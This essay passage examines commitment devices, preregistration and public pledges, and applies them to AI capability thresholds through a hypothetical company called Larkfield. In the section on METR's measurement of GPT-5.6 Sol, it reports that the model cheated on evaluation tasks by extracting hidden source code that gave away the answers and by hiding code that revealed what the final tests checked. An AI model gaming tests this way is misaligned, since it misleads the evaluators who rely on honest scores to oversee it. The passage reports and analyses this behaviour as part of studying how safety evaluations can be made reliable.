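Most of the customers who opened an account did not use it much. Half the accounts still held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos, and only six of the 62 customers with a target amount had reached it. The lock stopped customers from withdrawing money but didn't make them deposit any, and only two of the 202 set up the automatic transfers available to them.

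### Deposits that smokers forfeit

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) worked with the same bank on a contract that put smokers' money at risk. Marketers recruited 2,000 smokers, mostly by approaching people in the street, and offered the contract to a random 781 of them. Smokers who signed deposited at least 50 pesos and could add money for six months but not withdraw any. The bank then tested their urine for traces of nicotine. It returned all the money to those who passed and gave the deposits of those who failed or didn't take the test to charity.

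Only 83 people (11%) signed. About 12% signed when a bank employee offered to collect deposits every week, and about 4% when smokers had to bring the money in themselves.

Smokers could easily cheat on the six-month test by abstaining for a few days, because they knew the date. The researchers so put more weight on a surprise test at 12 months, when nobody had money at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were between 3.4 and 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, in which about 9% to 15% passed. Both ranges depend on assumptions about the two-fifths of the sample whom the bank never tested.

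This is a large effect for a treatment that nine in ten smokers refused. But 66% of those who signed failed the six-month test and lost their deposits. Those who failed had an average of 277 pesos at stake, compared with 1,080 for those who passed. Larger deposits may have helped people quit, but smokers chose how much to deposit, and those who were already succeeding had less reason to limit the amount.

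One woman who passed worked in a bar where customers kept offering her cigarettes. She told an interviewer that she had resisted because she was afraid of losing her savings. After the programme ended, she no longer had savings at stake, and she eventually went back to about 20 cigarettes a day.

Karlan disclosed that he was president of stickK, a company that offers commitment contracts online. This gave him an interest in a favourable result, but random assignment and urine tests reduced the risk of a biased reading.

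### Penalties that are too small

In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) let people choose their own penalty. She gave 913 people on low incomes a personal savings plan and a free ordinary account. She also offered half of them an instalment account, for which they promised fixed weekly or fortnightly deposits and chose a sum that would go to charity if they defaulted. A quarter could open a locked account like the one Ashraf and colleagues had tested, and the rest were a control group. John compared the groups' savings when each person's plan was due to end, after about 130 days on average.

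| Offer | Took it up | Average savings, compared with control group | Did not follow through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instalment account | 27% | 429 pesos more | 55% defaulted |
| Locked account | 42% | 148 pesos more | 79% made no deposit after the first |

The instalment account raised average savings nearly three times as much as the locked one, but most people who opened it lost money to penalties of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage.

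Most customers either stopped right after the opening deposit or finished the whole savings plan. Bad luck doesn't explain the early stops well, because illness or lost income would have interrupted plans at different points. John thinks a more likely explanation is that many customers chose penalties too small to overcome the temptation.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A woman can give up 300 pesos of spending when a deposit is due, in return for something worth 400 to her later. Her β, the factor applied to later payoffs in the film example, is 0.5, so when the deposit is due, the 400 feels like 200. She needs a penalty of at least 100 to make her save. But if she expects her β to be 0.7, she thinks the 400 will feel like 280 and that a penalty of 20 will be enough. She signs up for a 20-peso penalty, defaults and loses the 20 pesos. If she expected a β above 0.75, she would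 think she could save without a penalty and wouldn't sign.

The people most at risk know they have a problem but underestimate it. Someone who understands it fully may refuse to sign a commitment contract, because a penalty big enough to work would also hurt her if she fell ill and couldn't pay. John's data fit this account. People who seemed more aware of their temptation, on a rough survey measure, were less likely to sign, and those of them who did sign chose higher penalties and defaulted less.

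Higher stakes seem to help in some settings. In an experiment by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, cited in John's review, data-entry workers could choose a contract that roughly halved their day's earnings if they missed a target they had set. Workers who chose it met their targets 97% of the time, though the targets were cautious. But in a study of commercial weight-loss bets with an average stake of $143, only 20% of people won.

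Larkfield's executives could make the same mistake as John's customers. If they promised to give $1 million to charity for breaking their limit, but releasing the model early was worth $50 million to them, they would probably release it and pay.

### Why so few people pay for commitment

In theory, people who foresee their own lapses should be willing to pay for a device that prevents them. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, points out that nearly all the evidence of demand comes from devices that economists designed, and that participants will rarely pay for them. He can find only a few commercial products whose sole purpose is commitment, such as software that blocks websites and an alarm clock that jumps off the nightstand. (His own best device was free. He says he saved thousands of hours by deleting a chess app.)

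Schilbach's experiment on daytime drinking is an exception. According to John's review, 49% of participants chose payments that depended on passing a blood-alcohol test when this choice was free, and 32% still did when it cost them money.

One of Laibson's explanations is that commitment can be expensive, or risky when the future is uncertain. Another is that most people don't think they need it. He describes an online experiment by Annastasia Fedyk in which participants' actual β was about 0.82. They guessed 0.87 for other participants but 1.03 for themselves, which amounts to no present bias. The disputants in the bargaining experiments made a similar mistake by expecting bias only in their opponents.

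Laibson also argues that people get a lot of commitment without seeking it out. Employers impose deadlines and progress reports, colleges set weekly problem sets, and a mortgage forces its holder to save by repaying the loan. These institutions rarely advertise such restrictions. He suggests that people choose an employer or college by its reputation and by how well others have done there, without working out why those people did well. An organisation whose deadlines produce good results can therefore attract people who would never have paid for a deadline. This is plausible, but he supports it only with a theoretical model and everyday observation.

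Even the demand that experiments do find may not all be real. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered 1,248 people contracts about how often they would go to the gym. Many signed up to go more often, and they did exercise more. But about half of them also took contracts to go *less* often. It is hard to see how one self-control problem could explain both choices, so some of these people probably misjudged what the contracts were worth to them.

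Take-up also had little to do with how inconsistent people were over time, so a person's willingness to sign is weak evidence that a device suits them. Ashraf and colleagues had found that women who showed present bias in survey questions were about 16 percentage points more likely to open a locked account, but that result was only marginally significant, and they found no clear effect among men. When Carrera and colleagues made people more aware of their inconsistency, demand for contracts fell. They estimate that offering the contracts left consumers worse off overall, and that a subsidy for each visit could have achieved the same increase in exercise more efficiently.

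### Psychiatric self-binding directives

Even someone who foresees the temptation and sets a large enough penalty needs someone else to judge whether he has kept to the terms. A bank technician did this for the smokers with a test strip. The judgement is much harder with psychiatric self-binding directives, the closest real equivalent of Ulysses's orders to his crew.

People with bipolar disorder can have manic episodes, periods of extreme energy and confidence in which they may spend recklessly and refuse treatment they would want when well. In a self-binding directive, a person agrees in advance to compulsory treatment or admission to hospital during such an episode. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a study of the idea in Germany, the patient and the treatment team write and sign the directive together. An ordinary psychiatric advance directive needs only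 the patient's signature. The patient can't revoke a self-binding directive in the circumstances it was written for.

The Netherlands has had legal rules for self-binding directives since 2008 and updated them in 2020 (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*). A patient can specify when and how professionals may intervene against her will. The general law on compulsory care still applies. Under that law, compulsory care must be the only way to eliminate serious harm, proportionate to that harm, and effective (Dwang in de zorg, *What is the Compulsory Mental Healthcare Act?*). A judge has to authorise it, although a mayor can order a crisis measure. The current law also allows professionals to give forced medication at home (*Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*).

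Few Dutch patients have completed a directive, and professionals rarely provide compulsory care on the strength of one. The risks listed in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* include difficulty deciding when to activate a directive, trouble getting hold of it in a crisis, and professionals who don't comply with it. A clinician who ignores a directive because the patient now objects defeats its purpose, since the patient wrote it to override that objection. But *Choosing to limit choice* (2012) argues that too many detailed rules about activation threaten the control that directives are meant to give patients.

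The same Dutch study lists benefits such as earlier intervention, shorter periods of compulsory care and a better relationship between patient and clinician. Researchers from four European universities and hospitals concluded that the benefits clearly outweigh the risks, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Psychiatric advance directives have more advantages than disadvantages*. They drew on published arguments and interviews, which are weaker evidence of an effect than the randomised trials in the Philippines.

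Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, surveyed people on the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. About four in five of those whose written answers they analysed endorsed self-binding directives, mostly because illness distorts their thinking. The respondents had chosen to take part, and most had probably never used such a directive. Still, they had been both ill and well, so they were better placed than most people to compare the two states of mind.

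### The authority of the later self

A minority in that survey rejected directives. Some worried about how directives would work in practice or saw a threat to their human rights, and some thought their wishes when ill were valid too. The last objection raises the same problem as Captain Ahab's case, in which Schelling felt he was only taking sides between the earlier self and the later one.

Much depends on whether the patient can still make decisions. In *The role of patient competence in the new Dutch statute*, Vellinga, Hein and colleagues explain that competence is more central to the current law, and that when a patient lacks it, a representative must try to work out what she would have decided. A directive is then good evidence of her wishes. If she is still competent, enforcing it means overriding one competent decision with an older one. She may also have learned something since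 she signed, such as that a drug she agreed to has bad side effects. Regular reviews would help with this, but the Dutch study found that people evaluate and update directives too little.

Larkfield's executives would be competent in March by any medical standard, so nobody could overrule them on the grounds that justify treating a manic patient against her will. The case for holding them to their limit would have to rest on their agreement in January and their financial interest in ignoring it. They could still let an outside reviewer rule on the count, as the smokers did with the bank technician, as long as they could not dismiss the reviewer for a ruling they disliked.

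## Fixing the test before the result is known

Larkfield's count of break-ins is easier to reinterpret than a smoker's urine test, because someone has to decide which networks to include, how many attempts the model gets and whether a partial success counts. Scientists make similar choices when they analyse experiments, and psychologists have worked out how badly those choices can mislead them.

### How flexible analysis manufactures results

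Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong no more than 5% of the time. So when a treatment does nothing, a single planned test will still give a significant result, called a false positive, in about one study in 20. A researcher who runs several tests and reports whichever one is significant is more likely to report a false positive. With *k* independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is about 10% for two tests and 51% for 14.

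Different analyses of the same data overlap, so the formula doesn't apply to them exactly. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, estimated the false-positive rate by simulation. They generated 15,000 sets of random data for each scenario, usually with 20 people per group and no real difference between the groups, and counted how often at least one analysis came out significant.

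| What the researcher may do | False positives |
|---|---|
| Run one planned test | 5% |
| A. Measure two related outcomes, then test each and their average | 9.5% |
| B. Add 10 people per group if the first 20 show nothing | 7.7% |
| C. Adjust for gender, or look for different effects in men and women | 11.7% |
| D. Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| A and B | 14.4% |
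| A, B and C | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Someone who uses all four freedoms is more likely than not to find an effect that doesn't exist. Simmons and colleagues also used these freedoms in a study of real people. They reported that, among 20 students, those who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than those who listened to an instrumental track. The difference was significant after they adjusted for fathers' ages. They then revealed that they had also played a third song, asked about a dozen other questions and checked the results after every ten or so students. Without the adjustment, the difference was not significant.

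Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) don't think most researchers who try several analyses and report the one that works are dishonest. In about 30 articles on reaction times, they found that researchers had thrown out responses as "too fast" below 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, among other cut-offs. Each is defensible, so a researcher who wants a particular result can sincerely conclude that the cut-off that produces it is the right one. The practice later became known as p-hacking, after the p-value that measures significance. In a 2018 paper, the three recalled that many researchers, themselves included, had readily admitted to it and thought it about as wrong as jaywalking.

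Larkfield's executives want a *low* count, so their equivalent error is a falsely reassuring result. Suppose the model has a 24% chance of breaking into each network, so that it breaks into 12 out of 50 on average. Luck alone will bring the count below ten about 21% of the time. If the executives can order a rerun whenever they dislike the result, they have a 50% chance of getting a count below ten within three runs.

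### Preregistration and registered reports

Preregistration is meant to take these choices away before anyone knows which of them would help. On AsPredicted, a website that Simmons and colleagues launched in 2015, it works like this:

1. Before collecting data, the researchers answer eight questions. They state their main question, how they will measure the outcome, which groups they will compare, the exact analyses, the rules for excluding observations, and the sample size or what will determine it.
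2. The site produces a dated one-page document, which stays private until the researchers release it.
3. They run the study and the planned analyses.
4. They publish the results, labelling any other analysis as exploratory.

A registered report also involves a journal. The researchers submit their introduction and methods before they collect data, and reviewers can ask for changes. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the study whatever the result, provided the researchers follow it. Reviewers check this in the finished paper.

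Preregistration limits how a researcher can get a significant result. A registered report also removes much of the reason to want one, since publication no longer depends on it.

### Does it work?

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the main measure for judging the treatment, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

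In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved a heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to pick their primary outcome after seeing the results, nearly half of the trials might have looked like successes.

But other things also changed between the two periods. Kaplan and Irvin rule out a few explanations, such as a switch from placebos to tougher comparisons, but they acknowledge that fewer new heart drugs were winning approval from about 1998. In their data, 18 of the 25 later trials are also listed as starting before 2000, so many investigators may have registered trials that were already under way. Registration alone probably doesn't explain the drop from 57% to 8%.

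*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the first hypothesis tested in each of 152 ordinary papers and 71 registered reports in psychology. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Researchers may choose the registered format for riskier ideas, which would explain some of the gap, but it is hard to believe that psychologists predict their results correctly 96% of the time.

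Weaker forms of registration give less protection against bias. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examined 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials in leading economics journals. Economists can register a trial without saying how they will analyse it, and 39 of the 83 preregistered articles had no analysis plan. Registration alone made no detectable difference to p-hacking, but articles with an analysis plan showed less of it, at least around the usual 5% cut-off. In psychology, ordinary preregistered studies don't reliably report fewer positive results than similar studies without a plan.

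Researchers can write a plan and then not follow it. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015 against its protocol or registry entry. They counted a changed outcome as correct if the article disclosed the change. Even so, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies, and the articles included 365 new outcomes without saying that they were new. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two of the five rejected every letter they received, although all five had endorsed the reporting standard that the articles broke.

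Psychologists did no better at first. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined 27 early studies that had earned a "Preregistered" badge from a leading journal. Only two had followed their plans completely. Of the rest, one disclosed all its departures from the plan and nine disclosed none.

Departing from the plan can be sensible, for example when a measuring device breaks. The plan still helps if readers compare it with the article, but it seems that nobody at the journals in Goldacre's study had done so before publication. Writing down Larkfield's test in January will achieve little unless someone outside the executive team has the job of comparing the March result with the January document.

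### Can a fixed test repair a weak theory?

Some critics think preregistration addresses the wrong problem. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020), the psychologists Aba Szollosi, Chris Donkin and five colleagues argue that a test is informative about a theory only if the theory implies the prediction. If a theory is so vague that it could have predicted the opposite, a correct guess does little to support it, even if the researcher wrote the guess down first. If a theory is precise enough to determine the prediction and the analysis, the researcher already has little freedom to abuse.

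Defenders reply that preregistration was never meant to improve theories. Daniël Lakens, who worked on the comparison of registered reports, argues that preregistration lets others judge how easily a claim could have failed its test. Simmons and colleagues add that a researcher needn't predict anything, because the important part is the plan for measurement and analysis. It is also hard to build a good theory on a literature full of false positives.

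The defenders seem right that the practice is worth having, and the critics are right about its limits. Those limits matter a lot for AI, where there is little theory connecting a test score to real harm. Nobody knows whether a model that breaks into ten of Larkfield's 50 networks would cause serious damage if criminals got hold of it, so a number fixed in January may be wrong even though the executives can no longer move it.

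### What an AI company has to fix

A capability threshold needs at least five decisions in advance.

| Decision | What Larkfield could write in January | Excuse it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks | These 50 networks, running the software listed | "Three of them were too easy" |
| The effort | Ten attempts at each network, with the team's best tools | "We only had time for one attempt" |
| The pass mark | Ten networks in which the model opens a protected file | "Some of those break-ins were partial" |
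| The scorer | A reviewer whom the executives can't dismiss | "We checked the count ourselves" |
| The consequence | No release until the listed protections have passed their own test | "We'll add them next month" |

Effort is the easiest of these to overlook. AI researchers call drawing out what a model can do elicitation, and they do it by trying different instructions, giving the model tools or letting it try again. If a model has a 10% chance of breaking into each of the 50 networks on any one attempt, it will break into five on average with one attempt at each, and about 33 with ten. Executives who want a low count can get one without disputing the result if they are free to stop the attempts early.

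The choice of tasks leaves just as much room for judgement, even for people with no product to launch. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, revised its main set of software tasks in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated another 53, often changing the estimate of how long a task takes a person. These changes were meant as improvements and probably were. But a company that could make the same kinds of changes after seeing its own model's score would have many ways to lower that score.

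### The GPT-5.6 Sol measurement

METR uses those tasks to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its interim submissions that revealed what the final tests would check.

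METR had to decide how to score those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same test runs. Each treatment has some justification. The model didn't do the tasks as intended, so counting these attempts as failures seems fair. But it might have solved some of them honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut, so counting them all as failures could understate its ability. Leaving the attempts out avoids assuming either outcome, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

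Suppose a company had promised stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 30 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be below that threshold on the standard method and above it on the other two. Executives who wanted to release the model could choose the standard method and defend the choice in good faith.

METR already had a standard method, so it didn't have to choose one after seeing the numbers. Preregistration offers this protection, and it would have settled the company's argument. It wouldn't have made 11.3 hours a good measurement, though, and METR calls none of the three figures robust. The long end of the scale was unreliable in any case, since The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or more.

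METR concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself. It based this on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion may well be correct, but it depends on the kind of judgement that a threshold is supposed to make less necessary.

### "Have we reached it?"

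Anthropic ran into the same difficulty with biology. When it announced the third version of its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its capability thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected, leaving it in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

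Anthropic says that when it couldn't tell whether a model had reached a threshold, it applied the stronger safeguards anyway. It could do this because those safeguards were feasible at a reasonable cost. Holden Karnofsky, who helped invent this kind of policy in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) why the next thresholds were different. If Anthropic had declared that a model had reached the next threshold for weapons or for automated AI research, its policy would have required it to pause or slow down alone, which would have hurt the company badly. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that Anthropic's safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

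Karnofsky was arguing for a policy without that commitment, so the story helps his case. It is also awkward for an insider to admit about his employer, which makes it more believable. His assurance that the calls were reasonable deserves less weight, because people are poor judges of whether such pressure has affected them.

His account fits what happened at Larkfield, where nobody proposed raising the limit and the whole argument was about the count. A threshold is meant to keep people from deciding whether to stop when they badly want to go ahead, but it can leave them deciding whether they have reached it, with the same interest in the answer. Outsiders can check that more easily, because it is a measurement rather than a general judgement about risk. But the more a company would lose by reaching the threshold, the harder its staff will look for reasons to say it hasn't.

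### Ways to protect the measurement

Karnofsky's own remedy is to reduce the consequences of the finding. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports that describe how dangerous its models are, without having to show that the models meet a set standard, and he expects it to be easier to be honest when a finding doesn't trigger an excessive penalty. That is plausible, and it matches the reasoning behind registered reports. But a journal loses very little by promising to publish a negative result, whereas a company that removes the consequence loses much of the threshold's purpose. Some pressure on the company's judgement would remain anyway, because a report that a model is dangerous could still worry customers and regulators.

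A company that wants to keep the consequence can *give the scoring to an outsider*. By mid-2026, METR had tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its post. METR understood that they were checking only for confidential material, and says it changed no conclusions. Still, OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Anthropic's new policy requires outside experts without major conflicts of interest to review some Risk Reports, but Anthropic appoints the reviewers. The pollution auditors in Gujarat became more truthful under a system in which the plants could neither choose nor pay them.

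Numerical measures leave less to argue about, but people can mistake a clear number for an important one. In 2011, Simmons and colleagues recommended that researchers disclose every measure, condition and exclusion, and use at least 20 people per group. They later looked at 23 articles that cited these recommendations. The articles most often cited them only for the 20-person minimum, which Simmons and colleagues had come to regard as the least important part and "a comically low threshold". Only four cited them for full disclosure.

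A numerical limit is also more useful if the rule accounts for uncertainty. With the 30-hour limit, a company could agree to act whenever the top of the confidence interval is above 30 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would then trigger the rule under all three treatments, since even the standard method gives an interval that runs up to 40 hours, and the dispute over cheating would no longer affect the decision. A noisy test will stop more safe models under this rule, though this also gives the company a reason to pay for a better test.

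*Early warning margins* allow for the time a study takes. If models' measured ability doubles every four months and a proper study takes eight, the ability could quadruple before the results arrive, so the study should start when models reach a quarter of the threshold. The warning should lead to a modest step, such as starting the study or building the safeguards, so that nobody has much reason to dispute it. An outside tester can also make a judgement in advance. In its report on an earlier OpenAI model, METR recalled having judged that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create certain serious risks. It then had to decide only whether the new model was such an increment, and concluded that it was.

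The *burden of proof* determines what happens when the evidence is ambiguous. A company that has to stop only when someone proves its model is dangerous will almost never stop, while one that has to stop until it can show the model is safe enough may stop for a very long time. Karnofsky writes that more than nine months after Anthropic turned on its stronger biological safeguards in May 2025, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He concludes that a company that paused alone on such grounds would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm. This is a serious objection to requiring a pause until the developer shows its model is safe enough, but a much weaker objection to requiring a filter or tighter security in the meantime, which Anthropic managed to provide.

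Preregistration could combine several of these. In 2020, a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tried it on ordinary experiments by reviewing researchers' proposals before they ran the experiments. Safety tests also need some secrecy, because a model could learn the answers if published tasks got into its training data. Larkfield could keep its plan in a dated, private document, as AsPredicted does, as long as an outside reviewer holds a copy and can publish any differences between the plan and the test.

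A company writing its plan in January can't foresee everything, and it might not think to include a rule for a model that steals the answers. Larkfield could add a default that counts any result the plan doesn't cover as a break-in until the reviewer rules otherwise. The executives would then have to make their argument about outdated software to the reviewer, who gains nothing from accepting it.

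## Public pledges and the cost of breaking them

If Larkfield publishes the limit instead of keeping its test plan in a private document, staff, customers and legislators can object when the executives ignore it, as well as the reviewer. Political scientists have studied this pressure mostly in international crises. They use the term "audience cost" for the penalty that onlookers impose on someone who breaks a public commitment.

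### How a public commitment can bind

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis between two states as a war of attrition. At each moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down loses support at home, and loses more the longer the public confrontation has lasted.

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, explain that the domestic penalty for backing down from a public threat could affect a crisis in two ways. First, a leader who is bluffing risks more by making a public threat than one who means it, so the threat gives the opponent some evidence that the leader is serious. Second, a leader who didn't care enough to fight at the start may, after making the threat, come to prefer fighting to humiliation at home.

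Applied to pledges in general, the idea reduces to a condition. A pledge holds while

gain from breaking it < penalty × chance that people notice × chance that they agree it was a breach

Suppose Larkfield would gain $50 million by releasing a model early, and would lose $200 million in departing staff and customers if people concluded that it had broken its word. (All the figures here are invented.)

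| What Larkfield published | Chance people notice | Chance they agree | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No release if the model breaks into ten or more of these 50 networks" | 60% | 90% | $108 million |
| "No release if the model poses a serious cyber risk" | 60% | 20% | $24 million |
| The same vague pledge, with an outside evaluator who publishes the results | 95% | 20% | $38 million |

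Only a precise pledge binds the person who makes it. If a pledge refers to a "serious" risk, an evaluator makes a breach much easier to notice, but people still can't agree on whether a given result is serious.

Vague wording also makes the pledge useless as a signal of which companies are careful. Suppose publishing either pledge earns a company $30 million in goodwill, and a reckless rival intends to release its model whatever the test shows. If the rival signs the precise pledge, it must either give up the $50 million or face an expected penalty of $108 million, so it is better off not signing. If it signs the vague pledge, it gains $30 million and expects to lose $24 million, so it will sign, just as a careful company will.

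Even the precise pledge can fail if Larkfield's executives have persuaded themselves that the count is nine. They may then estimate only a 30% chance that anyone will call the release a breach, which lowers their expected penalty to $36 million.

### Experiments with imaginary presidents

In 2007, the political scientist Michael Tomz published a survey experiment that later researchers copied. Respondents read that one country had invaded another. In the simplest version, some then read that the US president had said the United States would stay out, while others read that he had threatened to send troops but hadn't. The United States stayed out in both cases, but respondents judged the president more harshly when he had made the empty threat. Levy, McKoy and colleagues, in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, report that 72% of respondents disapproved because the president had said one thing and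 done another. The figure falls to 61% when respondents who thought he was incompetent because he had misread the situation are excluded.

A pause commitment is a promise not to act, so a threat to act is a poor model for it. Levy and his co-authors tested both threats and promises in an experiment that divided 2,226 people into six groups. Some participants read about a president who promised to stay out of a war and then sent troops. He lost support, though less than a president who threatened to send troops and then didn't.

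The public punishes a president much less for breaking a pledge when he gives a good reason. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz ran similar surveys and found that the penalty depended most on how far the president controlled what the public heard early in the crisis. The penalties "shrink dramatically", in a phrase that Snyder and Borghard quote, when he can point to new information that makes backing down look prudent. Levy and colleagues found that citing new information reduced the penalty for both kinds of broken commitment. Respondents even rewarded a president who cited it when dropping a threat, but it helped less if he had promised to stay out.

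This is worrying for company pledges because an AI company controls most of the information about its own models. If Larkfield's argument about outdated software halved the penalty, the expected cost of breaking the precise pledge would fall from $108 million to $54 million, which is barely more than the gain.

Real penalties may be smaller than these surveys suggest. A respondent reads about the broken threat a minute before judging it, whereas news coverage might hardly mention it. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger also object that the treatment in the standard comparison is "double-barreled", according to *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)*, a set of university course notes. The president who backs down has also made a threat, so some respondents may be punishing him for being belligerent rather than inconsistent.

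People are also less likely to punish a broken commitment if keeping it would have hurt them. Clark reports in *Trade Rage* that Americans disapproved of a president for threatening to raise tariffs but generally supported him when he backed down, apparently because they didn't want to pay higher prices. An AI company's customers could easily react the same way if it broke a pledge to delay a model they wanted.

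### What happened in real crises

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and chose cases that should have favoured the theory, such as those with a clear ultimatum. They found hardly any, and no case in which a public that had opposed using force punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat. Where leaders did suffer, the public had usually wanted a hard line from the start, so it may have been punishing them for the policy rather than for breaking their word.

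The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012 from great-power crises that involved at least one democracy and ended without war. According to a reply by the political scientist Branislav Slantchev, Trachtenberg claims, among other things, that opponents ignore such commitments even when leaders make them, and that other factors explain the outcomes better.

This evidence is hard to interpret because leaders who expect a heavy penalty will avoid making the threat, so historians will rarely see the penalty imposed. Leaders' efforts to stay vague suggest that they do fear being caught backing down. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* estimates the penalties statistically from real disputes and finds that a free press matters, as we would expect if people have to notice a breach before they can punish it.

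But the same behaviour is a problem for anyone who hopes to bind leaders this way. Snyder and Borghard describe loopholes that leaders leave themselves, such as the Eisenhower administration's promise to respond to aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing". A leader who wants to escape a commitment can say that the opponent's act wasn't the kind he had warned about, that a boycott of the Olympics counted as carrying out the threat, or that he will respond later by raising the defence budget. Larkfield could similarly say that its limit never covered outdated software, that a new filter counts as stronger protection, or that it will add the rest next quarter.

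All of this research is about presidents and wars. Snyder and Borghard also limit their argument to threats made during a crisis, not commitments made well in advance, as an AI company's pledges usually are. The research supports the general condition better than it supports any estimate of how much a company would be harmed by breaking a pledge.

### Sixteen companies and the White House

Seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to search their own models for dangerous behaviour, to protect the files that make up a model (its weights), and to report what their models can and can't do. The commitments came with no penalty for breaking them and no system for checking whether companies kept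 them.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only about five months before the end of 2024.

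Protection of model weights had the lowest average score, which is 17% in the abstract and 23% in the results section. The figures apparently differ because the researchers list Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero but give it full marks in their table.

These scores count only actions for which a company published evidence, so they don't measure how many promises the companies broke. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish such evidence, and they may have good reasons to keep their security arrangements quiet. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but a company that wants to sell a model will do that anyway, so high scores don't show that the pledges changed anything. Still, an outsider deciding whether to punish a company can't distinguish a broken promise from one kept in private.

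The scoring also shows roughly how hard it is to agree on whether a pledge has been broken. Two of the researchers scored all 480 answers separately and agreed on 363, or about 76%. They blame much of the disagreement on the wording of the commitments. For example, the companies promised to work on "protecting children", and Meta got the point for partnering with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The public is unlikely to agree more often than two people who have studied the documents closely.

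Even the scope of the commitments was open to argument, because the first seven companies made them only for models more powerful than any then on the market. A company that trailed the leaders could claim that the commitments did not yet apply to its models.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. More people watch the leading companies, so the gap is consistent with public attention enforcing pledges. But Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories' normal business already fitted the commitments better, which would explain the gap without any penalty for breaking a pledge.

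### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

A pledge with a number in it can still be vague. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It publicly promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", where compute means computing power.

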